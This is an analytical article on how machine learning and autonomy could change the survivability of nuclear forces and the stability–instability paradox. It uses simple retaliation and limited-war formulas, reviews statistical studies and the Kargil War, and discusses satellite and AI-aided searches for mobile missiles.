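# Machine learning, autonomy and the stability–instability paradox in nuclear deterrence

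## Nuclear retaliation, stability and the kinds of AI involved

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if some of those weapons would still be usable after a first strike. Since the 1950s, strategists have therefore spent much of their effort on where to keep the weapons, how to conceal them, and how to get orders to them through a damaged communications network. Artificial intelligence (AI) bears on each of these problems. Software that recognises objects in satellite images may help an attacker find missiles, and similar software may help the missiles' owner disguise them or stay in contact with them.

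The effect on the likelihood of war is hard to predict. A technology that made every nuclear force safer would reduce the danger of a nuclear first strike. But it might also make limited war more likely, according to the stability–instability paradox, Glenn Snyder's claim that a more stable nuclear balance makes lower levels of violence less stable.

### Surviving a first strike

A state has a second-strike capability when it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. Mutual vulnerability exists when two rivals both have this capability and neither can protect itself from the other's retaliation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, use the older name, mutually assured destruction, and write that it led the United States and the Soviet Union to give pre-emption a smaller role in their war plans.

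Counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear weapons, delivery systems or command system rather than its cities, undermine this condition. A force's survivability is the share of it that the owner can expect to use after an enemy first strike. States can keep that share up by hardening their forces, hiding them or building more of them.

Hardening means putting a missile in a reinforced concrete silo, or a command post deep underground. An attacker usually knows where a silo is, so the concrete helps only while the attacker's warheads are too inaccurate or too few to destroy it. Hiding means keeping the attacker from knowing where to aim, by sending missiles to sea in submarines or moving them around on land on mobile launchers, which are road vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles. Having many weapons helps only if the owner spreads them out, so that the attacker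 faces more targets than it can hit. In the early 1950s the United States kept its bombers and atomic bombs at a few densely packed airfields, which left them open to a surprise attack. Some proposals called for better protection, but the emphasis was on proposals to send the bombers off first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent.

Horowitz and colleagues attribute the current weakness of counterforce largely to the difficulty of finding mobile missiles and submarines and then tracking them long enough for a weapon to arrive. Machine learning matters to nuclear strategy because it is good at sifting large amounts of data for a few objects of interest.

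### What "stability" means

First-strike stability means that neither side has an incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats it as the essence of the looser term "strategic stability". In his account, war can still happen under a stable balance, but only because a government deliberately chooses it, not because each side fears that the other is about to attack.

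Arms-race stability is the absence of an incentive to enlarge a nuclear force for fear that the opponent could gain by striking first in a later crisis. It involves the same fear as crisis stability, but over years instead of minutes or days. A step that strengthens one can weaken the other. For example, a state that discovers its missiles are vulnerable may build many more of them, which makes a first strike less attractive but gives its rival a reason to build more too.

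*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) takes a narrow definition of strategic stability from the analyst Pavel Podvig, in which countries are confident that no adversary could undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional or cyber means. The term can also mean, much more broadly, that nuclear powers are not fighting one another, and governments do not always make clear which sense they intend. Two states could meet the narrow definition while their soldiers exchanged fire across a border. Snyder's paradox is about such cases, and it makes sense only if one keeps the two meanings apart.

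### How much retaliation gets through

A short formula shows what a counterforce attack has to achieve:

**warheads delivered in retaliation = N × s × c × d**

Here N is the number of warheads in the force before the attack, s the share that survives it, c the chance that the launch order arrives, and d the share of launched warheads that penetrate the enemy's missile defences. Take a state with 100 warheads. An attacker destroys 70 of them (s = 0.3), the order has a nine-in-ten chance of getting through to the rest (c = 0.9), and interceptors stop one warhead in ten (d = 0.9). Then

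100 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 24.3

or about 24 warheads.

The attacker has succeeded militarily by destroying more than two thirds of the opposing force, but 24 nuclear explosions over its cities would be a catastrophe without precedent, and it is hard to think of a political aim that would justify it. To reduce the expected number of explosions to one, with c and d unchanged, the attacker would have to destroy nearly 99 of the 100 warheads (s = 1/81, or about 0.012). Even a small surviving force may therefore deter an attack. In the late 1950s the US Navy argued similarly that a small number of submarine missiles that an enemy could not reach would deter as well as a much larger number on land. The submarine missiles would also give leaders more time, because they would not have to launch them at once or lose them.

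This kind of deterrence can still weaken in a crisis, because a leader may compare the 24 warheads expected in retaliation with the number that would arrive if the other side struck first, rather than with zero. If the other side launches its whole force first, s = 1 and, with the other terms unchanged, 100 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 warheads arrive. A leader convinced that war is coming anyway might prefer 24 to 81. The other side also has a reason to strike first, since it can deliver 81 warheads if it fires now but only 24 if it waits for the attack. First-strike stability therefore depends on the gap between the two figures as well as on the number of warheads that would arrive in retaliation, and the gap closes as s approaches 1.

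The average also doesn't show how failures cluster. A launch order may well reach every surviving launcher or none of them, so the example becomes a nine-in-ten chance of 27 warheads and a one-in-ten chance of no retaliation. Small forces are more likely to fail completely. With 10 warheads and the same values, the expected retaliation is 2.4 warheads, and the chance that nothing lands is about 14 per cent if each warhead survives and penetrates independently of the others. An attacker would still face roughly a six-in-seven chance of losing at least one city. Real forces would probably do worse, since one intelligence breakthrough could expose many launchers together.

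### Automation, machine learning and autonomy

"AI" is a loose name for several techniques, and they fail in different ways.

Rule-based automation follows if-then instructions that people wrote in advance. Armed forces have used it in nuclear systems since the 1960s. One use is relaying launch orders. Horowitz describes the American Emergency Action Message system, which automatically delivered the order to commanders in the field once a human had activated it. The Soviet Perimeter system, which could pass on authority to launch if an attack silenced the leadership, did not use machine learning either. According to Horowitz and colleagues, rule-based systems can improve reliability in predictable settings, as an airliner's autopilot does, but often perform poorly in novel ones. Rule-based automation produced a false Soviet warning of attack in 1983.

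In machine learning, a program derives its rules from data rather than from definitions written by engineers. Engineers show the program many images, often with labels, and it adjusts its internal settings until its answers fit. It can then classify new images, usually with a figure for its confidence. The obvious nuclear task is finding mobile missile launchers in satellite or drone imagery. The method requires enough examples, and Horowitz points out that no large dataset of real nuclear attacks exists. Developers of a learned warning system would therefore have to train it on simulated attacks, with a higher risk of error.

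Large language models are machine learning systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. In a nuclear setting, a model could condense many intelligence reports into a page for a commander. Horowitz observes that recent studies of AI and strategic stability give these models particular attention, though the studies deal mostly with the possible future effects of integration.

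Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a task after activation without further human input, and engineers can achieve it with written rules, learned rules or both. A ballistic missile that steers itself after launch is autonomous in that one task, and missiles did this decades before anyone applied machine learning to them. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish supervised autonomy, in which a human oversees the system, from full autonomy, in which it runs for a period without oversight. The distinction would matter greatly for an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, because radio signals travel poorly through seawater, which would make the vehicle hard to recall.

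### Which term each use changes

The formula offers a way to sort the many proposed uses of AI. Some appear on both sides of the contest.

| Task | Main technique | Term | Effect on retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting mobile launchers in imagery | Machine learning | s | Lowers it |
| Tracking submarines with sensors and underwater drones | Machine learning, autonomy | s | Lowers it |
| Planning decoys, disguise and movement | Machine learning | s | Raises it |
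| Separating real missile tracks from false ones | Machine learning | c, sometimes s | Raises it if accurate |
| Relaying launch orders through damaged networks | Rule-based automation | c | Raises it |
| Attacking or defending command networks by cyber means | Machine learning | c | Either way |
| Summarising reports for leaders | Large language models | c | Either way |
| Telling warheads from debris and assigning interceptors | Machine learning | d | Lowers it |
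| Delivering a warhead without a crew | Autonomy | s and d | Raises it |

Attack warning appears under two terms because leaders can use it in two ways. Earlier warning gives them more time to issue an order before an attack cuts their communications, which raises c. If they launch before the enemy's warheads land, their missiles escape destruction and s rises towards 1. The formula assumes a real attack, so it leaves out the risk that leaders launch in response to a false alarm, or because a language model's misleading summary persuades them that an attack is under way.

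Halving any term halves the result, but some terms are harder to halve than others. In the worked case, an attacker halves s by destroying 85 weapons instead of 70. To halve d, missile defences that stop one warhead in ten would have to stop more than one in two. So once an attacker can destroy most of a force, a modest improvement in finding targets greatly reduces the number of weapons that survive.

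No row of the table changes N, because software does not add warheads, but it can give governments a reason to add them. If better surveillance cut s from 0.3 to 0.15, the owner of 100 warheads would need 200 to deliver the same 24, and arms-race stability would suffer. The United States and Russia no longer have a treaty to restrain such a response. New START, their last nuclear arms control agreement, expired in February 2026, as Gebara (2026) noted in written testimony to Congress.

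### What is in use and what is only proposed

There is little public evidence about AI in nuclear forces, and Horowitz judges its integration to be at too early a stage to assess its effect on stability empirically. Attack warning is better documented than most areas. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early-warning systems as semi-automated: they detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. The other uses Agahi discusses are possibilities, such as comparing a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles and recognising a faulty sensor from its readings.

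In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would combine radar, satellite imagery and classified reports into a picture of missile threats, with a delay of no more than five seconds, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). Existing tools struggle to distinguish objects that fly close together, according to the solicitation. The unit wants alerts that can feed human analysts or automated workflows. Military Times also reports partnerships between Northrop Grumman and the AI firm Camgian, and between BAE and Scale AI, to bring AI into missile defence, which bears on d.

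Accounts of how fast nuclear forces are adopting AI differ in tone. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said the Pentagon is integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernises its nuclear forces and their command system. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview with two former US officials, says in its introduction that AI is starting to creep into nuclear command and early warning. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some progress continues on cybersecurity for nuclear command. These statements can all be true, since Correll was describing a broad programme and, in Salem's report, did not say which nuclear tasks AI would perform.

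Scharre and Depp also report that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. Those operations were conventional, but the skills involved are close to those an attacker would need to lower s. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not cover this kind of work because it concerns the decision to use the weapons, not the search for an opponent's.

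The leading example of autonomy in delivery is Russia's nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed autonomous underwater vehicle, which Gebara lists among the novel systems in the country's modernisation. Horowitz, who calls it Poseidon, describes it as more a torpedo than a platform. In theory it could wait for years near an enemy coast, out of reach of a first strike on Russia and of ballistic missile defences, but he notes a continuing dispute over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment.

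## How the stability–instability paradox works

In 1954, before the paradox had a name, Western strategists were considering what a Soviet hydrogen bomb would mean. The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart argued that the weapon made full-scale war less likely and, to the same extent, made "limited war pursued by widespread local aggression" more likely. Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* presents this as a widely held view at the time.

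Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, gave the idea its standard form in a 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. He argued that stability at the nuclear level undermines stability at lower levels. If neither side has what he called a "full first-strike capability", roughly the ability to attack without suffering serious retaliation, and both know this, they will feel less inhibited about fighting on a smaller scale. Snyder's own example, quoted in Johnson's *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (2024), was the limited use of nuclear weapons. Later writers have applied the argument mostly to conventional attacks, proxy wars and border fighting.

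For NATO this was a practical problem. In 1955 the alliance had fewer than 25 effective fighting divisions, against 28 to 30 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in the western Soviet Union, according to Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*. The United States relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation to make up the difference. As the Soviet arsenal grew, that threat became harder to believe, because carrying it out would have meant losing American cities for the sake of France or West Germany. Soviet leaders could therefore imagine seizing territory in Western Europe without starting a nuclear war. (Later analysts questioned whether the Soviet army really was so superior, but the argument needs only the belief.)

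Washington responded by deliberately making escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe as a trip wire and put tactical nuclear weapons there, so that an invasion would create some risk of nuclear war even if no American president decided to start one.

Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, restated Snyder's claim in 1984. He accepted its logic but doubted that governments could rely on it, since they have imperfect information and imperfect control over their forces. He wrote that the stabilising effect of a nuclear stalemate was "not trivial" but "not so powerful". Snyder had also seen that the two levels affect each other. For example, a state losing a limited conventional war might find that not striking first had become much more damaging and risky, which would make the nuclear balance less stable than when the war began.

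### The red-line and brinkmanship models

Snyder did not explain in detail why a stable nuclear balance should produce more violence below the nuclear level. Later writers offered two explanations that are hard to reconcile. Christopher Watterson named them in a 2017 article on the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan.

In the red-line model, limited conflict increases because leaders trust that it will not turn nuclear. Both governments dread nuclear war, so each expects the other to keep the fighting below a limit that neither wants to cross. In the brinkmanship model, leaders use limited conflict to pressure the other side, which fears that the fighting might turn nuclear. A government that can tolerate more of this risk may win concessions.

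In Johnson's summary, the red-line model predicts a negligible risk that low-level aggression will cause an all-out nuclear war, while the brinkmanship model predicts a risk that nobody can remove. He considers the red-line model dominant among scholars and policymakers but argues against it, partly through fictional scenarios of a war over Taiwan.

Brinkmanship rests on what the economist Thomas Schelling called the "threat that leaves something to chance". A threat to start a nuclear war over a disputed province is not believable if the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a government can credibly take steps that slightly increase the risk of an unintended nuclear war, such as sending troops to the front or raising the alert level of its missiles, and refuse to back down until its opponent gives way. Schelling described this contest as a competition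 in risk-taking. The risk is real because neither government has full control. A warning system may malfunction while officers are expecting an attack, a unit may misread its map, or a conventional strike on a communications centre may accidentally cut off nuclear forces too.

Safety measures can lead both sides to take more risks in such a contest. Jervis compared it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Better brakes would not make the game safer, since the drivers would go faster to be as intimidating as before. Johnson expects the same of AI in nuclear command and control. It may improve warning and give leaders better information, but rivals who want to frighten each other would then act more boldly until the danger was as great as before. This argument is theoretical and applies only to governments that seek danger as a source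 of pressure. A government that only wants to avoid an accident would benefit from the safety improvements.

### When a limited attack pays

The disagreement is easier to follow with a simple inequality. A limited attack pays if

**qG > k + pD**

where q is the chance that the attack succeeds, G the value of what the attacker would gain, k the conventional cost, p the chance that the conflict escalates to nuclear war, and D the nuclear damage the attacker would then suffer. The figures in the table are invented for illustration, and the units are arbitrary.

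| Case | qG | k | pD | k + pD | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | 11 | No |
| Uncrewed weapons halve the conventional cost | 10 | 3 | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | 8 | Yes |
| Counterforce cuts the nuclear damage to 200 | 10 | 6 | 0.5% × 200 = 1 | 7 | Yes |

At the starting point, nuclear weapons deter the attack even though there is a 99.5 per cent chance that nobody would use them. Without the nuclear term, the attacker would come out 4 ahead. In the second row the nuclear balance is unchanged, but the attacker risks fewer soldiers, which is enough to make the attack worthwhile. In the third, the attacker can now destroy most of the opponent's nuclear force. If damage is proportional to the number of warheads that arrive, a fall in damage from 1,000 to 200 means that about five warheads arrive instead of the 24 in the earlier example. Few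 governments would regard five nuclear explosions as only a fifth as bad as 24, so the inequality probably overstates how much counterforce encourages them to attack.

Both calculations also assume that p stays at 0.5 per cent. The attack is no longer worthwhile once p passes 0.7 per cent with the cheaper weapons, or 2 per cent with counterforce. Although counterforce has the higher threshold, it is also more likely to push p past it, because a government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early.

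No one can measure p this precisely, because there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers from which to estimate it. Yet at the starting point, a leader who estimates p at 0.3 per cent attacks, because the costs come to 9, while one who estimates it at 0.5 per cent does not. Kapur points out that what matters here is the probability of escalation that decision-makers perceive, and that their perceptions can change.

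Under the red-line model, leaders believe p is close to zero because both sides have secure forces, so the nuclear term drops out. Under the brinkmanship model, p stays above zero, which gives the attacker some leverage because the defender faces the same risk. Suppose the defender values the disputed territory at only 4 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A 0.5 per cent risk of nuclear war then gives it an expected loss of 5, so it does better to give up the territory. The risk therefore raises both the attacker's expected loss and q, its chance of success.

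### More force and more risk

In the table above, the attacker can change k or D without affecting the other terms, but this is seldom possible in practice. A larger force is more likely to win, but it may also be more likely to set off a nuclear war. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) models this trade-off formally, whereas earlier standard accounts of brinkmanship gave military strength almost no role. In the model, the challenger chooses how much force to bring, which determines its chance of winning a conventional fight. The defender then decides how much nuclear risk will accompany that force. A main result is that the challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

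A second example shows how the challenger's choice of force depends on how steeply the risk of escalation rises with the size of the force. The gain G is 20 and the nuclear damage D is 1,000. A small force has a 40 per cent chance of success, costs 3 and carries a 0.2 per cent risk of escalation, so its net value is 8 − 3 − 2 = 3. A large force has an 80 per cent chance of success and costs 6. If it raises the risk only to 0.3 per cent, its net value is 16 − 6 − 3 = 7, and the challenger sends the large force. If it raises the risk to 1.2 per cent, its net value is 16 − 6 − 12 = −2, and the challenger sends the small force instead.

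In his abstract, Powell calls the steeper trade-off a "less stable strategic balance" and presents the result as a formal version of the stability–instability paradox. This may confuse readers who know Snyder's work, because Snyder linked low-level violence to a more stable nuclear balance. Powell's result concerns how challengers divide their efforts between large and small wars as large ones become more dangerous. It does not support the idea that a safer nuclear balance makes small wars more common.

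A challenger would like to escape the trade-off. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), a threat of conventional action can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent only if the challenger has an option that would succeed militarily while staying below the level of escalation it wants to avoid. In the inequality, such an option has a high q and a low p. A precise weapon that its owner can tightly control might provide this option, but a fast, unpredictable weapon would not, even if it were cheap.

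Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disputes Powell's assumption that adding force always adds nuclear risk. In Schram's model, the risk builds up over time, and evenly matched armies fight for longer. In one of his figures, which uses illustrative settings rather than estimates, the chance of a nuclear exchange is about 9 per cent when each side is equally likely to win and about 3.5 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A government worried about escalation might therefore send an overwhelming force to end the war quickly.

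Schram thinks this helps explain the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when 30,000 troops encircled Budapest and crushed the revolution in eight days despite the possibility of Western intervention. He gives India's actions in Kashmir in 2019 as another example. In the *Appendix For "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025), he also objects that Powell lets the defender set the level of nuclear risk publicly and credibly, much like announcing a higher alert level. A defender could bluff about the level of risk more easily than about troops.

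Two of Schram's other results complicate the paradox. In his model, greater nuclear risk always makes war less frequent, but it can make unopposed challenges more frequent. If neither side cares much about the prize, the defender may decide that a war with nuclear risk is not worth fighting, and a challenger who knows this can take the prize unopposed. The nuclear risk per unit of time is also higher when states automate their launch decisions or have accident-prone forces, so a change in nuclear command could discourage limited war even if the balance of conventional strength stayed the same.

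The model covers only disputes that threaten neither state's existence, and it lets only the defender choose how much to arm. Schram leaves open whether a larger opening attack or faster decisions might themselves raise the danger of escalation. If they do, a quick war would be less safe than his figures suggest.

### When fear makes a first strike pay

A different calculation applies once leaders think that nuclear war may be coming whatever they do. In that case a state that cares only about limiting the damage strikes first if

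**D1 < r × D2**

Here D1 is the damage a state would suffer after striking first, D2 is the damage it would suffer if the other side struck first, and r is its estimate of the chance that the other side will strike if the state doesn't strike first.

In the earlier example of an opponent with 100 warheads, 24.3 arrive in retaliation and 81 if the opponent launches first, so pre-emption reduces the expected number of arriving warheads when r exceeds 24.3/81, or 30 per cent. This threshold equals s, the share of the opponent's force that would survive, because the other terms cancel out. If 90 per cent of the force would survive, a leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of being attacked for pre-emption to have this effect, but if only 5 per cent would survive, just over 5 per cent would be enough.

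In peacetime r is tiny, and even a vulnerable force is in little danger. Limited war can raise r, which connects the two conditions. The events Snyder listed, such as losing a conventional war or suffering a limited nuclear strike, may lead one side to believe that an all-out attack is coming. If r then passes either government's threshold for pre-emption, the limited war becomes a nuclear one. So p, the chance of escalation in the limited-attack condition, depends partly on how low that threshold is.

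Eroding an opponent's survivability therefore has two opposing effects on the limited-attack condition. It reduces D, which makes an attack look more attractive, but it is also likely to raise p, which makes the attack look more dangerous. The net effect depends on how much D and p change.

The two sides' incentives differ when only one can threaten the other's forces. Suppose state A can destroy 95 per cent of state B's warheads while B can destroy none of A's. A's threshold for pre-emption falls to 5 per cent. B gains no protection by striking first, because A could still retaliate with its full force. For B, D1 equals D2, and since r cannot exceed 1, B never meets the condition for striking. But B has other reasons to act early. It may disperse its missiles, let junior commanders fire them, or plan to launch as soon as its radars indicate an attack. Schram notes that a state about to lose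 its second-strike capability might take dramatic steps to weaken its opponent's ability to attack. Any of these actions would make A more afraid of B and raise A's estimate of r towards its already low threshold.

### What changes in survivability imply

The table sets out what follows from the two conditions under each model. The entries are deductions and not observations.

| Change | Pre-emption | Limited conflict, red-line model | Limited conflict, brinkmanship model |
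|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces become easier to destroy | More tempting for both sides | Less of it, because leaders no longer trust that it will stay limited | More of it, because there is more risk to exploit, until the danger frightens both sides off |
| Only B's force becomes easier to destroy | More tempting for A, with pressure on B to fire early | B is more cautious; A is bolder unless it fears early use by B | A can bear more risk and presses harder; B's alerts become more frightening |
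| Both forces become safer | Less tempting for both sides | More of it | Less of it, though some risk of accident remains |

The pre-emption column is the same under both models. The models contradict each other in the top and bottom rows, where the change affects both sides. A technology that made every nuclear force safer would therefore have an uncertain effect on limited war, even if engineers knew exactly how well it worked. In the middle row, A is freer than before if it thinks B would rather lose a province than start a hopeless nuclear war, but not if it thinks B would panic.

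In Snyder's stability–instability paradox, limited conflict becomes more likely because all-out war has become less likely. Writers on new military technology sometimes use the name more loosely, for any technology with both stabilising and destabilising effects, such as software that gives leaders earlier warning of an attack but also produces false alarms. That software does not fit Snyder's definition, because both effects concern the risk of nuclear war rather than smaller conflicts. An uncrewed aircraft that makes border raids cheaper does not fit it either, because the raids would increase even if the nuclear balance stayed the same.

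Kapur defines strategic stability, for the purposes of the paradox, as a low probability that conventional conflict will escalate to the nuclear level. First-strike stability is a narrower condition. Secure forces usually improve both, but two states with perfectly secure missiles could still face a high risk of escalation if their commanders were free to use short-range nuclear weapons on the battlefield.

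### Statistical tests

Nine states have nuclear weapons, which gives 36 pairs, and many of those pairs have no dispute that could lead to fighting. Statistical tests of the paradox therefore have few relevant cases.

Robert Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) compared the conflict records of pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons. When both states had them, the odds of war were much lower, but lower-intensity conflict was more common. War was more likely when only one state had them. The combination of fewer wars and more small clashes when both states are nuclear-armed is what one would expect from Snyder's argument, and Johnson counts the study among those that follow the red-line interpretation. But the pattern does not by itself favour that interpretation, since brinkmanship could also produce it.

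*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, challenged these findings. Using different statistical methods, they found that pairs of nuclear states were neither significantly less likely to fight wars nor significantly more likely to clash at low levels. Cause and effect may also run the other way. States that already fight each other have a strong reason to acquire nuclear weapons, so a pair like India and Pakistan would have a violent record whether or not the weapons contributed to it. And because wars between nuclear powers are rare, results can depend on how researchers classify a single episode such as Kargil.

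Bryan Early and Victor Asal's *Nuclear Weapons, Existential Threats, and the Stability–Instability Paradox* (2018) comes closer to the brinkmanship model. Johnson cites it as support for the view that the paradox encourages low-level aggression while increasing threats to states' survival. If so, the upper level is less stable than the red-line model assumes.

In *No Paradox Here?* (2021), Francesco Bailo and Benjamin Goldsmith used synthetic counterfactuals to try to deal with the lack of suitable comparisons. The method combines other pairs of states into an artificial pair whose history of conflict resembles that of the real rivals until they acquired nuclear weapons. The difference between the two pairs afterwards is an estimate of the weapons' effect. Bailo and Goldsmith applied the method to India and Pakistan, China and India, and the United States and North Korea, and found only limited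 support for the paradox as a general theory. They also criticised earlier scholars for concentrating on the US–Soviet and India–Pakistan rivalries because these seemed to show the paradox, and for then interpreting the history with the theory already in mind.

The method handles reverse causation better than comparing all pairs of states does, but three rivalries cannot establish much about the rest. Together, the studies leave open whether the paradox has had any measurable effect. None measures what leaders believed about escalation, which is where the two models differ.

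### Kargil

Scholars discuss the Kargil War more than any other case. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. The two armies fought in the mountains for about eight weeks, but the conflict did not spread into a wider conventional war. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, links the conflict to Pakistan's growing reliance on proxy fighters in the region after India first developed nuclear weapons.

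An official Indian inquiry, the Kargil Review Committee, afterwards concluded that a major conventional war might still be possible despite the tests, but only up to a threshold, and that Pakistan had exploited the margin below it. Krepon read this as partial acceptance of the paradox. He considered it well shown that tensions rose as the two countries acquired nuclear weapons, but thought it too early to say whether such rivals would reliably avoid a major war. Sumit Ganguly, a scholar of South Asian security, was more confident. In *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* (2008), he argued that nuclear weapons were critical in keeping both Kargil and the 2001–02 crisis from becoming full-scale wars.

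Kapur agrees that nuclear weapons made Pakistan bolder but denies that the paradox explains why. His argument depends on Pakistan being the weaker conventional power. If both governments had believed that a conventional war was very unlikely to turn nuclear, Pakistan's weapons would have given it little protection against the larger Indian army, so it should have been cautious. India should have felt free to hit back across the border. Instead, Pakistan attacked, and India kept its forces on its own side of the line.

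Kapur concludes that both governments took the nuclear danger seriously. A small attack was unlikely to lead to immediate nuclear use, but a full-scale Indian counter-attack might have, so Pakistan could use limited force while deterring a larger response. The danger also drew in foreign governments, which might have pressed for a better settlement than Pakistan could have won alone. In his account, more nuclear instability produces more limited violence, up to a point. Policies that make nuclear war less likely would therefore encourage small attacks if the red-line model is right, but might discourage them if Kapur is right.

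Watterson tested both models on the same war and concluded that they are mutually exclusive, so one cannot use trust in the red line to explain why Pakistan attacked and fear of escalation to explain why it hoped to succeed. India's restraint is the harder fact to explain with the red-line model, but it does not rule the model out. Kapur himself notes that international pressure may limit escalation in South Asia, and a government can hold back to keep foreign support as well as from fear of nuclear war. Proponents of either model can also cite the 2025 fighting between the two countries.

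## Finding mobile missiles on land

Russia, China and North Korea keep some of their nuclear missiles on mobile launchers. A launcher is much easier to destroy than a concrete silo, so it survives only if the attacker doesn't know where it is. For a state that relies on mobile launchers, the share of the force that survives a first strike (s) depends mostly on how well it can hide them. A lower s lowers the attacker's threshold for pre-emption.

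Destroying a launcher takes six steps, and the attack fails if any one of them fails.

| Step | What the attacker has to do | Main limit | Help from machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Image the area, or pick up signals, while the launcher is there | Orbits, cloud, terrain, radar power | Small |
| Detect | Notice an object of interest in the data | Volume of data | Large |
| Classify | Tell a launcher from other vehicles | Resemblance, few training images | Large, but with errors |
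| Track | Follow the launcher until a weapon can arrive | Gaps in coverage | Moderate |
| Pass on | Get the position to a unit in range, with permission to fire | Communications, human decisions | Moderate |
| Hit | Reach the launcher before it moves away or fires | Speed and distance | Small, unless the weapon can search for itself |

If each of the six steps works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). Perfect detection and classification would raise that only to 81 per cent (0.95⁴). To destroy 95 per cent of the launchers, an attacker would need every step to work more than 99 per cent of the time. Better recognition software can therefore help an attacker a great deal but still leave it well short of a disarming strike.

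### The case that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that computers have weakened the two main ways to protect a nuclear force. More accurate weapons have undone much of the benefit of hardening, and better sensors are now making concealment less effective too. Lieber and Press conclude that nuclear stalemate is reversible, and they think this explains why nuclear powers have kept competing as if their arsenals did not make them safe.

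Greater missile accuracy has made silos more vulnerable. According to Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985, and would have about a 96 per cent chance today. If the two warheads succeed or fail independently, the chance for a single warhead has risen from about 54 to 80 per cent. A state that fears an American strike therefore has more reason to put its missiles on the road, where the attacker must find them first.

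Press describes several trends in sensing that reinforce each other. Drones and unattended ground sensors now supplement the satellites and crewed aircraft used in the Cold War. Some ground sensors detect the vibration, sound or radiation of a passing vehicle. Long-endurance drones can watch a site for hours instead of photographing it once, so an attacker can learn how launcher crews behave in peacetime and may be able to follow them in a crisis. These sensors and aircraft produce more data than analysts could sort by hand, and Press thinks machine learning suits the task because it picks out faint patterns in noise.

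Sceptics reply that early versions of recognition software were easy to fool. Press expects the software to become harder to fool as developers train it on more examples of missile launchers and as processors get faster. Even the sceptics, he adds, accept that the people who run nuclear forces will feel less sure that those forces will survive. This doubt matters in a crisis whether or not the software works, because a government acts on what it believes about its own missiles.

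These arguments indicate the direction of change but don't put a figure on s. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise describes a "growing ability" to attack other states' nuclear forces despite their mobility, which could mean a rise from 5 to 20 per cent of launchers destroyed or from 80 to 95. Lieber and Press also accept that arsenals are not becoming equally vulnerable. Countries with considerable resources can keep their forces survivable at considerable cost, while those facing rich and technologically advanced opponents will find it harder, so on this account North Korea has more reason to worry than Russia.

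### What satellites can image

Satellites matter most in peacetime, when aircraft cannot fly over an opponent's territory, and at the start of a war, when air defences can shoot aircraft down. Satellites have also become far cheaper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares the French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s with the SkySats of the American company Planet. Each SPOT satellite weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and had a resolution of 10 metres. Each SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre. In 2024 Planet's 21 SkySats could photograph a given place about six times a day on average.

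Six evenly spaced visits a day would come four hours apart. A launcher averaging 40 kilometres an hour could drive 160 kilometres between them. Planet intended to expand the constellation to allow as many as 30 visits a day, which would cut the interval to 48 minutes and the distance to 32 kilometres.

Optical satellites also need daylight and a fairly clear sky, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions hold over land about 30 per cent of the time. An attacker planning to destroy a whole force at once would want to see all its bases at the same time, which is much harder. Using hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that all four were observable together less than 1 per cent of the year. They conclude that even continuous optical imagery should not pose a significant threat to nuclear forces. An attacker could still use it to learn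 a good deal about routines, shelters and roads, which helps in later stages of the search.

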